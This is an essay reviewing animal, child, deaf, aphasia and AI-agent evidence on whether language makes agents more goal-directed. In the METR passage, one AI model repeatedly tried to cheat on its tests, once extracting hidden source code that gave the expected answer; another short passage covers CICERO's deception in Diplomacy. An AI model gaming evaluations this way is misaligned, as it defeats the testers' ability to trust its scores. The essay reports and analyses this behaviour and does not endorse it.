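Boysen and Berntson (1995), in *Responses to quantity*, gave two chimpanzees a task in which pointing at the dish they wanted meant losing it. One chimpanzee saw two dishes with different amounts of candy, from one piece to six, and pointed to one. The experimenter gave that dish to the other chimpanzee and the remaining dish to the one that had pointed. If the dishes held one piece and four pieces, the chimpanzee had to point at the one piece to get four.

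Sarah Boysen writes in her review *Primate Numerical Competence* that her group had wanted to study deception and expected the task to be easy. But the chimpanzee pointed at the larger dish on nearly every trial, even when the choice was between one piece and six. The chimpanzee's partner, who had received the larger share for 24 sessions, did no better when the two swapped roles.

The researchers then tested these two and three others one at a time, to see whether the presence of a rival was the problem. Over 20 sessions of 16 trials each, the five chimpanzees were right on 26 to 31 per cent of trials, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When the choice is between one piece and four, a chimpanzee that is right 30 per cent of the time gets an average of 1.9 pieces per trial (0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1). One that pointed at random would get 2.5, and one that followed the rule would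 get four.

All five had already learned some numerals. In training, they first matched candies to cards bearing the same number of magnets, and the experimenters later replaced the magnets with numerals. One chimpanzee, Sheba, could walk round three hiding places, find numerals at two of them, and then pick the numeral for the total. She did this from the first session, without any training in addition, so she seems to have treated the numerals as amounts and not just as familiar shapes.

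Boysen and Berntson next replaced the dishes of candy with numerals but kept the same rule, so a chimpanzee that pointed at "1" when the other card was "4" received four candies. The chimpanzees pointed at the smaller numeral from the first trial. Their performance fell below chance again when the candy dishes came back and recovered when the numerals returned. *Quantity-based interference and symbolic representations in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (Boysen, Berntson and colleagues, 1996) reported the same immediate improvement in all five animals.

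The immediacy is important because an animal that had to learn the rule from the numerals would have needed some trials. The chimpanzees had probably learned the rule while they were failing with candy, but the sight of the larger pile kept them from applying it, which is roughly how Boysen and Berntson explain the result. If so, the chimpanzees gained no new goal or knowledge of the task from the numerals, but could now act on what they already knew. On Dung's account, that is a gain in goal-directedness, because the chimpanzee now chooses according to what each action will bring. It is also a good within-system comparison, because the animal and the rule stay the same.

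Numerals may have helped only because they are not edible. To check this, Boysen's group used pieces of gravel, each bigger than a candy, but kept candy as the reward. Two of the five chimpanzees scored about halfway between their results with candy and with numerals, but the difference for the whole group was not significant. The visible size of the larger pile therefore seems to be a large part of the problem, whether or not the pile is edible. Boysen, Mukobi and Berntson (1999), in *Overcoming response bias using symbolic representations of number by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, also had the chimpanzees choose between a numeral and a dish of candy. They chose correctly more often than chance and about as well as with two numerals, so replacing only one of the dishes with a numeral was enough to help them.

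This is probably not an effect of language, since the chimpanzees had only a handful of symbols for amounts and little or no grammar. In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) note that people, too, can reduce a picture of nine objects to the figure "9" as well as to the word "nine", and report that mathematical reasoning produces no response in the language areas of the human brain. The chimpanzees' success is good evidence that symbols can help an agent control itself, but weaker evidence that linguistic competence can.

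### Apes that manage without numerals

Later experiments also weakened the idea that an ape needs symbols to do this. Vlamings, Uher and Call (2006), in *How the Great Apes Perform on the Reversed Contingency Task*, tested 18 apes (chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans) at Leipzig Zoo over 30 sessions of 16 trials. On half the trials, the apes saw raisins in open dishes, one against four or none against four. On the other half, coloured lids hid the raisins, and the apes had already learned which amount each colour stood for.

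All four species began below chance, like Boysen's chimpanzees. By the last ten sessions, six of the 18 apes were above chance in every condition, including those with visible food. Sandra, a chimpanzee, was right every time when choosing between one visible raisin and four. Another chimpanzee, Jahaga, was right on 25 per cent of those trials, and on 2.5 per cent when she had to point at an empty dish to get four raisins.

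The lids helped, but only from the second block of ten sessions, whereas the numerals had helped at once. The lids may have taken longer because the apes had first spent many trials learning to pick the colour that meant four. The researchers also mixed the two kinds of trial, which makes it harder to tell what apes can do without symbols, because practice with the colours might have taught them to cope with visible food. But when the choice was between one raisin and four, the apes began to improve earlier with visible raisins than with covered ones, the opposite of what we would expect if they had learned from the colours.

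Other primates have learned without any colours to help them. Vlamings and colleagues describe two orangutans, tested by Robert Shumaker's group, that reliably chose the smaller number of grapes after 7 and 14 sessions. But these two had shown no strong preference for the larger amount beforehand, so they had little to overcome. Rhesus macaques in another experiment did start with that preference, and they needed 1,087 trials on average to learn the ordinary version of the task. One needed 2,700. In *Brown Lemurs Can Master the Qualitative Version of the Reverse-Reward Contingency*, two lemurs learned to point at the food they liked less and then applied the rule to new pairs of foods.

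So symbols are a shortcut here, but Boysen's chimpanzees spent years learning them, and humans provided them. No chimpanzee in these experiments noticed that the candy was distracting and asked for the numerals, or tried to picture them. A person on a diet who mutters "not the cake" is supplying her own symbol, which is closer to what people mean when they say that language makes us fuller agents.

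### Children who talk to themselves

Having words is not enough for this kind of self-control. Three-year-olds talk a great deal, but they too have serious trouble pointing at the smaller reward to get the larger one, as Vlamings and colleagues note. Stephanie Carlson, Angela Davis and Jamie Leach found in *Less Is More* (2005) that three-year-olds did better when something else stood in for the sweets, and best when a mouse stood for the small amount and an elephant for the large one. In other experiments, children are better at waiting for a reward when they look at a picture of the sweets instead of the sweets themselves. Since a picture isn't a word, children seem to benefit, much as the chimpanzees did, from a stand-in that is less exciting than the reward.

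The Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky proposed in the 1930s that speech takes on this role as children grow. First a parent tells the child what to do, then the child says it aloud to herself, and eventually she says it silently. A four-year-old doing a jigsaw might say "now the corner" before reaching for a corner piece. Such remarks are common, but it is hard to tell what effect they have. Children may talk more when they find a puzzle difficult, so those who talk most may do worst even if talking helps them all.

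Experiments that make children talk, or stop them from talking, are more informative. Vygotsky's colleague Alexander Luria had young children squeeze a rubber bulb when a light came on, and reported that saying a command aloud improved their control at a certain age. Scott Miller, Jane Shelton and John Flavell tried to confirm this in 1970 and found no benefit. Jane Lidstone, Elizabeth Meins and Charles Fernyhough (2010) found better support for Vygotsky. They gave children aged seven to ten the Tower of London, a planning puzzle in which the child rearranges coloured balls on pegs to match a pattern in as few moves as possible. Children did worse while repeating a word than while tapping a foot, and those whose performance dropped most tended to be the ones who talked to themselves when they were free to.

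Psychologists have used a card game to study how children switch from one rule to another. A child sorts pictures of red and blue rabbits and boats by colour, and then the experimenter asks her to sort them by shape. Most three-year-olds keep sorting by colour. Like the chimpanzees, many of these children seem to know the new rule without following it. Philip Zelazo, Douglas Frye and Tanja Rapus showed in 1996 that they can answer correctly when asked where the rabbits go in the shape game, and then put the next rabbit in the wrong place.

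Natasha Kirkham, Loren Cruess and Adele Diamond (2003) asked children to name the relevant feature of each card before sorting it. In the shape game, the child would say "rabbit" instead of the experimenter saying it, and more three-year-olds then managed to switch. This seems to show language directing action, because a single word picks out one feature of the card and leaves the other in the background, but Ulrich Müller, Zelazo and colleagues failed to reproduce the benefit in 2008. Benjamin Yerys and Yuko Munakata found in 2006 that words can also make switching harder. Children were more likely to keep following the old rule if the experimenter had named it clearly, for example as "the colour game", than if the instructions had been vague.

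The evidence on naming is too mixed to support a strong conclusion. The game also depends on spoken instructions, so a child who speaks well may do better only because she understands what the adult wants. *The shifting shelf task* describes a non-verbal alternative that avoids this problem and suits both preschool children and chimpanzees.

### Deaf children with and without early sign language

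Experimenters may not deprive a child of language, but many deaf children go without it for years. According to *American Sign Language Syntax and Analogical Reasoning Skills*, 95 per cent of deaf children have hearing parents who do not sign, and in a survey from 2009 to 2010 only 5.8 per cent of hearing parents in the United States said they used American Sign Language. If such a child hears too little to learn to speak, she may not encounter a full language until school. The few deaf children with signing parents learn sign language from birth and reach the same milestones at the same ages as hearing children learning to talk.

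Comparing deaf children who have signed from birth with hearing children can separate the effects of deafness from those of missing language. Some researchers think that hearing trains self-control and attention, perhaps because sounds arrive in sequence. If so, deaf children should have difficulties whether or not they sign. *The Impact of Early Deafness on Brain Plasticity*, a review of brain studies, cites evidence against this from Hall and colleagues. They found that deaf children who had signed from birth had similar executive functioning, which includes resisting impulses, holding a plan in mind and switching between tasks, to hearing children of the same age and sex. However, they measured it by questioning parents, who may have different standards for their own children.

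Performance tests suggest the same thing. In *Sensory experience modulates the reorganization of auditory regions for executive processing*, deaf participants as a group responded more slowly than hearing ones on every executive task. Earlier studies that tested only deaf people who had signed from birth found them as fast as hearing people, or faster. The study of American Sign Language above also found that, among pupils at schools for the deaf, those who had signed from an early age were better at reasoning by analogy.

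Late access to language thus seems to harm self-control, but the harm may come from years without proper conversation rather than from a lack of words to think with. A deaf child whose parents sign also gets explanations, jokes, warnings and stories, and grows up with adults who know how to get her attention. A child without a shared language misses most of this. The distinction matters little in practice for a child, who needs language to have conversations, but it affects what we can infer about an artifact, which might have all the words without having had this upbringing.

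More specific evidence comes from Nicaragua, where deaf children who came together in new schools from the late 1970s created their own sign language. Its first users had few signs for thinking and knowing. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) tested whether signers could predict the behaviour of someone with a false belief, such as someone who looks for a toy where he left it because he didn't see anyone move it. The first users, by then adults, did worse than younger signers who had learned a richer version of the language. Two years later, the adults had learned more signs for mental states and their predictions had improved. They had jobs and families, so long experience of dealing with others had not been enough by itself to teach them to make these predictions.

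### Adults who cannot talk to themselves

If language still helps adults control what they do, keeping their inner speech busy should weaken that control. Researchers usually do this by having people repeat a word such as "the" aloud during another task. Michael Emerson and Akira Miyake (2003) asked people to go down a list of numbers, alternately adding and subtracting. Repeating a word made switching between the two much slower, but tapping a foot did not. The slowdown was smaller when each problem had its own plus or minus sign. People were apparently using inner speech to remind themselves what to do next, and a printed sign could largely replace that reminder.

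Alexa Tullett and Michael Inzlicht found in 2010 that people have more trouble restraining themselves when their inner speech is blocked. Participants had to press a button for one signal and hold back for another. They pressed when they shouldn't have more often while repeating a word, which interferes with inner speech, than while drawing circles.

Johanne Nedergaard, Mikkel Wallentin and Gary Lupyan (2023) systematically reviewed 101 studies of this kind and concluded that inner speech probably helps people remember and sort things that have obvious names, do mental arithmetic, remind themselves of a task and hold back a response. They found less evidence that it helps with reasoning about detailed visual material or understanding other people's beliefs. So the effects are fairly specific, and they are effects on performance. A person muttering "the, the, the" gets slower and makes more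 mistakes, but she doesn't lose track of what she is trying to do or start acting at random.

Some apparent effects of language are effects of doing two things at once. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us* gives the example of the false-belief test. In one experiment, adults did worse on the test while doing a verbal task but not while doing a non-verbal one. When other researchers made the two tasks equally hard, both impaired performance to a similar degree. A 2026 review, *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks*, adds that researchers use a wide variety of word-repetition tasks and that it isn't always clear which is appropriate. A single figure for how much inner speech contributes would therefore not mean much.

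Repeating a word also leaves most of a person's language intact. She can't easily rehearse a sentence, but she still knows what the words mean. If the repetition doesn't impair her performance on a task, the task may need no language, or it may need a part of language that repetition doesn't disrupt.

### Reasoning after language is lost

Aphasia is the loss of language after brain damage, such as from a stroke. In severe cases, people can neither form nor understand sentences. Rosemary Varley and colleagues (2005) studied three men who could not reliably tell "the lion killed the man" from "the man killed the lion". All three could still calculate, and they knew that 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 have different answers, even though these expressions differ in much the same way as the two sentences.

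Fedorenko and colleagues describe many cases in which people with severe aphasia could still solve logic problems, reason about causes, carry out plans, find their way around or understand what someone else believed. Tests showed that their command of words and grammar was impaired, not just their speech or hearing. In brain scans of healthy people, the areas that respond when someone understands or produces a sentence do not respond when she does arithmetic, works on a demanding puzzle or figures out what somebody else is thinking. Those tasks involve other networks. Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that, at least in mature brains, there is no unequivocal evidence that any form of thinking requires words or syntax. They think language is mainly for communication, and that its properties look like those of an efficient code for passing information between people.

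Watumull disputes their conclusion in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*. He argues that language, like art, has no purpose, and that it creates thoughts, which people share primarily with themselves. His arguments draw on aesthetics and linguistic theory, and they don't explain how the three men did their sums.

Juliana Baldo and colleagues (2005), however, found that stroke patients with worse language did worse on a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning. Healthy people also did worse while their inner speech was blocked. The correlation among patients could arise because a stroke that destroys language often damages neighbouring regions that do other things. But a man who has no grammar and calculates correctly is hard to explain if calculation requires grammar. The two findings are compatible if language makes some tasks easier but is necessary for none of them.

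People who have lost the use of sentences but still understand others' beliefs are also a problem for Bermúdez, who argued that we can examine a thought only by putting it into a sentence. A man who knows that his wife wrongly believes the keys are in the drawer is thinking about a thought. If he has lost the use of sentences, he must be doing this some other way. Bermúdez could reply that some of the man's language survives, or that understanding a belief takes less than examining the evidence for it. The second reply seems possible, but patients who reason scientifically come rather close to examining evidence.

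### Acquiring an ability and exercising it

Everyone in the aphasia studies had spoken for decades before falling ill. Their success is evidence about what an adult needs to exercise an ability, but it is weak evidence about what a child needs to acquire it. Similarly, a cook who learned a dish from a recipe may later make it from memory, but it doesn't follow that she could have learned it without the recipe.

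Language may help people learn to understand false beliefs without being needed afterwards. The Nicaraguan signers got better at it as they learned signs for mental states, but adults with severe aphasia can still do it, and blocking inner speech doesn't particularly impair it. Language seems to help people both acquire self-control and exercise it. Deaf children with late access to language have trouble with self-control, which suggests that language helps people acquire it, and adults become more impulsive when their inner speech is blocked. The chimpanzees' numerals mainly helped them apply a rule they had already learned.

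Fedorenko and colleagues draw a firm conclusion only about mature brains, and describe the evidence on whether language helps thinking develop as complex and controversial. Aphasia therefore doesn't show that language adds nothing to agency, because language may have helped the patients become the agents they are.

Neither effect carries over directly to a system that acquires language before the ability to act. A child wants things and reaches for them well before she can say "no" to herself, so the word has an existing impulse to restrain. Boysen's numerals similarly helped because they weakened the pull of a visible pile. A language model connected to a robot arm isn't drawn to the larger pile. The habit it needs to overcome may itself be verbal, such as advising people to telephone a restaurant that has no telephone, and more language might not correct it.

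Unlike a child, a language model acquired whatever ability to plan it has largely from text, so language was necessary only in the trivial sense that the model had little else to learn from. This doesn't tell us whether systems learn to plan better from language than from trial and error, which is how Butlin's reinforcement-learning systems learn. Learning from text also doesn't give the model everything that deaf children with late access to language lack, which may be conversations as much as words.

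To test the exercise of linguistic competence, an engineer can stop a language agent from writing out its reasoning, which resembles making an adult repeat a word to block inner speech. But the adult still has her eyes, her memory of the last few minutes and her sense of what she was doing. For some language agents the written text is the only record of the previous step, so removing it might impair them far more than any experiment on inner speech has impaired a person. Aphasia has no good counterpart in language agents either. Brain damage can remove a person's language and spare her reasoning because the human brain keeps them largely apart, and a network trained to continue text may not divide its work in the same way.

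## Tests of artificial agents with and without language

Since 2022, engineers have been comparing language agents that write out their reasoning with agents that don't. The best-known early comparison is *ReAct*, by Shunyu Yao and colleagues at Princeton and Google. They had Google's language model PaLM play ALFWorld, a text game in which the player does household chores by typing commands. To put a clean plate on a shelf, for example, the player has to find a plate, wash it at the sink and carry it to the shelf.

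Yao and colleagues gave the model a few worked examples before each game. In one version, the examples contained only commands and their results. In the other, they also included short remarks between the commands, such as a note that a plate is probably in a cupboard and still needs washing, and the model then wrote remarks of its own. The researchers tried six sets of examples on 134 new games. With remarks, the model completed 71 per cent of the games using the best set and 48 per cent using the worst, compared with 45 per cent at best without them. In a simulated online shop, remarks raised the share of successful purchases from 30 to 40 per cent. On questions that required looking things up in Wikipedia, they raised the share of correct answers only from 25.7 to 27.4 per cent.

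An agent that writes more also computes more, since the network runs once for every word or part of a word. Yao and colleagues partly controlled for this by testing a version whose remarks covered only the current situation and what the agent still had to do. It wrote plenty of text but completed 53 per cent of the games at best, so the content of the remarks seemed to matter. However, people wrote the example remarks, which included advice on how to divide up a chore. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting* (2024), Mudit Verma, Siddhant Bhambri and Subbarao Kambhampati varied the examples and used later models. They found that the content of the reasoning made little difference, and that success depended mostly on how closely the examples resembled the new task.

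The experiment doesn't show how an agent without language would perform, because the version without remarks is the same model, trained on the same text, and still types commands in English.

### A negotiator with a separate planner

Language and planning are easier to separate when engineers build them as different parts. CICERO, which Meta presented in 2022, plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Players negotiate in private, then reveal their moves all at once, and they don't have to keep their promises. One part of CICERO predicts the other players' moves, partly from their messages, and chooses CICERO's own. A language model then writes messages that fit the plan.

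CICERO played 40 online games of Diplomacy against 82 people. It won 25.8 per cent of the available points on average, about twice its opponents' 12.4 per cent, and ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than one game. But Meta's researchers had also built Diplodocus, a program for the version of the game without messages. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two versions of Diplodocus scored higher on average than every person who played more than two games.

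Programs can therefore plan very well in this game without talking. But Diplodocus's opponents could not talk either, so this doesn't show that CICERO's messages were useless. A player who stays silent while six others make alliances is in a much worse position.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) used two dozen new games with people to examine what CICERO's messages achieved. The researchers compared the moves each player made with those she had intended before talking and those she had proposed in messages. If a player meant to stay put, received a proposal to attack and then attacked, the message had probably persuaded her. If she proposed one move and made another, she may have been deceiving someone. CICERO consistently outplayed people but was worse than them at persuasion and deception, so its success came mainly from its strategy.

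CICERO shows why the dimensions of agency should be considered separately. Language gave it a way to influence people that the silent planner lacked, but most of its skill at reaching its goal did not come from language. A more direct test would have the same planner play silently against people who keep talking to one another.

### Robots that reason in words before moving

Researchers can use robots to study more closely how words might improve an action. A vision-language-action model is a network that takes a camera image and an instruction, such as "put the carrot in the bowl", and produces movements for a robot. As *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) explains, engineers can represent each movement as a few text symbols, so a model already trained on pictures and text learns to output movements the same way it outputs words.

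Zawalski and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained such a model to write before it moves. It writes a plan, then the current step, the direction to move in, and the positions of the gripper and the objects it sees, before outputting the movement. The relatively small language models inside these robots did poorly when simply asked to think step by step, so the researchers used other trained models to add written reasoning to existing recordings of robots and trained the robot's model on the result.

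On tasks with unfamiliar objects, scenes or instructions, a robot model that wrote out its reasoning before moving had a success rate 28 percentage points higher than OpenVLA, a strong model that moved without writing first. The researchers used no new recordings of robots, but the reasoning they added contained new information, such as each object's location. Some of it was hardly language, such as the gripper's position, which was a pair of numbers.

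Google DeepMind used a similar method in Gemini Robotics 1.5 (2025). A robot told to sort laundry by colour may first write that white clothes go in one bin and coloured clothes in the other, and then that it should pick up the red sweater. Google DeepMind reported that the same model got further through multi-step tasks with this written reasoning switched on than with it off.

It seemed natural to conclude that the robots did better because they consulted what they had written. Research in 2026 makes this doubtful. *TacitVLA* (2026) compares three versions of the same robot model:

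- No Reasoning, which never learns to write any reasoning.
- Explicit Reasoning, which learns to write it and uses what it has just written when it chooses a movement.
- TacitVLA, which learns from the same written reasoning, but whose movements never depend on what it writes at the time.

TacitVLA matched Explicit Reasoning in all four comparisons, so learning to produce the reasoning was enough to get the benefit. It also acted as quickly as No Reasoning because it didn't have to finish a text first, so extra computation can't explain the benefit. The two reasoning versions trained on identical material, which makes the difference between reading and not reading the words unusually clear.

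Other groups have moved the reasoning out of words. *Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026) begins with written reasoning and gradually replaces it during training with internal states tied to images and movements, so the finished robot writes nothing before it acts. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) finds that longer or more explicit reasoning does not help in itself. The reasoning has to be reliable and relevant to the movement, and it can make performance worse if, for instance, it gives the wrong location for a cup.

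These robots fit a pattern in the human evidence, where language may help someone acquire an ability that she can later use without it. They also provide some of the best evidence from machines for the causal reading, because reasoning in words during training made the same kind of system better at reaching its goals. It is unclear whether the reasoning had to be in words, since arrows and outlines drawn on the images could plausibly have taught a robot some of the same things. Even the robots that write nothing began with a network trained on text and still take instructions in English, so we can't learn from them how a robot would do with no language at all.

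### Diamonds with and without words

DreamerV3, an agent with no language, learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools in a landscape of blocks. Danijar Hafner and colleagues reported the result in *Nature* in 2025. Diamonds are rare and lie deep underground, and a player needs an iron pickaxe to mine them. Making the pickaxe requires a furnace and iron ore, mining the ore requires a stone pickaxe, and so on back to chopping wood.

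DreamerV3 began with no information about Minecraft and no recordings of human players. It learned to predict what would happen after each action, and practised in games simulated from those predictions. In each game, it received a point the first time it reached each of 12 milestones, from collecting a log to collecting a diamond. Every agent the researchers trained found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of continuous play at normal speed. DreamerV3 is the kind of reinforcement-learning system that Butlin counts as a minimal agent, and it learned to do things that are useful only for what they make possible later.

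Voyager, by Guanzhi Wang and colleagues (2023), uses GPT-4 to play Minecraft. The language model proposes its own next task, writes a short program for it, reads the error messages and saves the programs that work. Voyager made wooden, stone and iron tools in all three of its runs and diamond tools in one. A ReAct agent that also used GPT-4 failed to make even wooden tools in three runs, so writing down its reasoning was not enough for GPT-4 to play well.

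Comparing DreamerV3, which does not use language, with Voyager, which does, cannot isolate the effect of language because the two agents also differ in almost every other way.

| | DreamerV3 | Voyager |
|---|---|---|
| What it receives | An image and a list of its possessions | A description of the game in text |
| What it controls | Individual movements, with simplified crafting | Programs that call ready-made functions, such as one for mining a block |
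| Prior information | None | Whatever GPT-4 had learned from text, including writing about Minecraft |
| Practice | 100 million steps, with points for milestones | At most 160 rounds of prompting, without changing the network |
| Diamonds | Found by every trained agent | Diamond tools in one run of three |

DreamerV3 also had help from its researchers, who made blocks break faster than in the normal game. Voyager needed far less practice, but it had access to what millions of players had written and didn't have to learn how to walk or aim, so we can't attribute the whole difference to linguistic competence.

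Kolby Nottingham and colleagues (2023) made a fairer comparison with an agent called DECKARD. They asked a language model to guess which items a player needs to make other items, and let a reinforcement-learning agent test these guesses in Minecraft. The same agent explored more efficiently with the guesses than without them, which favours the causal reading. But the agent mainly gained a list of recipes, and a programmer's table of ingredients might have helped as much.

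### Fluency and the length of tasks

The measured agency of AI models rose slowly while they were learning to write well, and steeply once they could. We would expect the opposite if linguistic competence were most of what makes an artifact a fuller agent. The measure is the 50% time horizon, which METR, a non-profit organisation in California that tests AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the time people typically take for tasks that a model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR gives people and models the same tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer.

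A simplified version of this curve gives the chance of success as 1/(1 + *t*/*h*), where *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon then succeeds on 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and a third of two-hour tasks. In METR's measurements, the curve is steeper for some models than for others. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by the time a person needs, so a model with a 12-hour horizon hasn't necessarily worked alone for 12 hours.

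GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes. In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is over 270 times as long. GPT-4 already wrote fluent, grammatical English, so formal competence could not have improved nearly enough to explain the increase.

Several other things changed. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) notes that agents often had more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out single steps. It attributes the improvement up to then mainly to greater reliability and recovery from mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Developers also began to train models heavily with reinforcement learning on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. This training is closer to how DreamerV3 learned than to learning a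 language. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it drove much of the progress in those areas. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, links the faster growth of time horizons since 2024 to spending on this kind of training.

A defender of the claim about language can fairly reply that reinforcement learning taught these models to use language better, and so improved their functional linguistic competence. That may be true, but functional competence includes planning, so the reply is nearly circular as an explanation of why the models plan better.

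METR's figures also need caution. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a wide range, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks available. METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had in May. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are too unlike real work to tell us much, and quotes METR's own list of differences: the tasks are scored automatically, they involve no other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalise mistakes.

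Cheating can also make test results hard to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. The model tried to cheat more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR has good reasons not to count this as a success, but a system that finds an unexpected way to a high score may still be strongly goal-directed, even if its testers didn't intend the goal.

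Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, though most of the human times in the new task set are estimates. METR also added tasks that require judgement. It asked models to design tests of AI systems for its own staff to use, and the staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although they can discuss philosophy at length.

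A similar gap appears in real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring a model's training, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing code to run one. Poor English caused none of these failures. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from figures like these that METR's measurements badly overstate what agents can do at work.

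### Games without instructions

Unlike METR's tasks, the puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, come without instructions. A player sees a grid of coloured squares, can take a few kinds of action, and must discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. People who had never played before solved all the games. The games contain no text, so a model can't simply repeat what people usually write about them.

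The score depends on efficiency as well as success. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the benchmark divides the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the model needed, and squares the result. If the person needed 10 actions, a model that needed 20 gets 25 per cent for that level, and one that needed 100 gets 1 per cent. A model gets no extra credit for using fewer actions than the person. Only actions in the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time without lowering its score.

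At first, the highest score was only 0.37 per cent. After ARC Prize revised its March release scores in April, the highest was 0.50 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.6. The same model had a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks. Within a few weeks, tests showed that one fluent system could do a skilled programmer's day of work but could hardly play a game that ordinary people pick up unaided. Both tests concern goal-directed behaviour, and the model's command of English did not predict its result on either.

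The scores then rose quickly. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released about three months later, scored 7.8 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels.

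Some of the increase may come from practice with similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and could have trained it on puzzles of this type. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unusual way.

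The most useful comparisons for the causal reading use a single model and change what it keeps from one move to the next. In the official test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the software discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what happened when the company kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of cutting it off. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the new score of 38.3 per cent with the official 7.8. That is nearly a fivefold increase, but OpenAI's title gives only a tripling, so the two figures may not come from the same test conditions. Either way, the same model, with the same command of English, scored far higher when it could build on its earlier reasoning.

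ARC Prize made a similar comparison with GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model select notes to carry forward. A second harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
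| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

On the standard harness, letting the model reason more raised its score by 24 points. When its earlier reasoning was preserved, more reasoning made almost no difference because the model already solved nearly everything. An agent evidently needs to reason more if it has to work out the rules again from its notes on every move than if it remembers them.

The model's record of its earlier reasoning helps it much as the stored note helped Ana's reminder program, but it is less clear that its benefit depends on words. ARC Prize describes the preserved reasoning as opaque, so outsiders can't read it, and a store of wordless internal states might work just as well. Whether the reasoning that people can read reflects what drives a model is a separate problem.

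ARC Prize also observed that Astra invented its own shorthand for each game, writing the rules as short logical statements and using them to plan. Unlike Boysen's chimpanzees, Astra made its own symbols when it needed them, which is much closer to what Clark and Dennett had in mind. This is perhaps the most suggestive evidence for the claim about language. But nobody has reported testing Astra without the shorthand while keeping everything else the same, so how much it contributes is unknown.

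Later results change the conclusion only slightly. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100 per cent with the Provider Adapter. The winner of the separate competition for programs that run offline scored 72.56 per cent.

### Whether a language model uses what it has

A high score on a game or programming task depends on both what a system can do and how steadily it pursues its goal. Everitt and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its abilities towards the goal it has been given. In one kind of task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from a set of blocks, and each measurement of a block's height contains some error. A model that can measure carefully but measures each block only once is not very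 goal-directed.

The researchers first test each of the model's abilities separately and work out how well it should do if it used them all fully. They then compare this with how well it actually does. Suppose choosing blocks at random gives a tower of 40 centimetres on average, full use of the model's abilities would give 90, and the model builds one of 70. Its goal-directedness is then (70 − 40)/(90 − 40), or 0.6. A weaker model that could build only to 70 centimetres, and did so, would score 1.

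Most of the models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were not fully goal-directed. Their scores were fairly consistent across tasks, and encouraging prompts changed the scores only moderately. All these models were fluent, so fluency evidently doesn't ensure that a system uses its other abilities. But the models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since trained their successors much more heavily on long tasks. The study also included no version without language, so we can't tell from it whether language made the models more goal-directed.

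Elija Perrier and Michael Timothy Bennett argue that language can make an agent less stable. In *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025), they point out that the underlying model keeps no state of its own between calls, generates words partly at random, and may respond differently to two prompts with the same meaning. Notes and tools reduce these problems but don't remove them, because the agent also uses its notes and tools through text. An agent that books a cheap flight when asked for "the cheapest" and a comfortable one when asked for "the least expensive" has no settled aim of its own. Perrier and Bennett want developers to measure whether an agent remains identifiable, continuous and consistent before relying on it.

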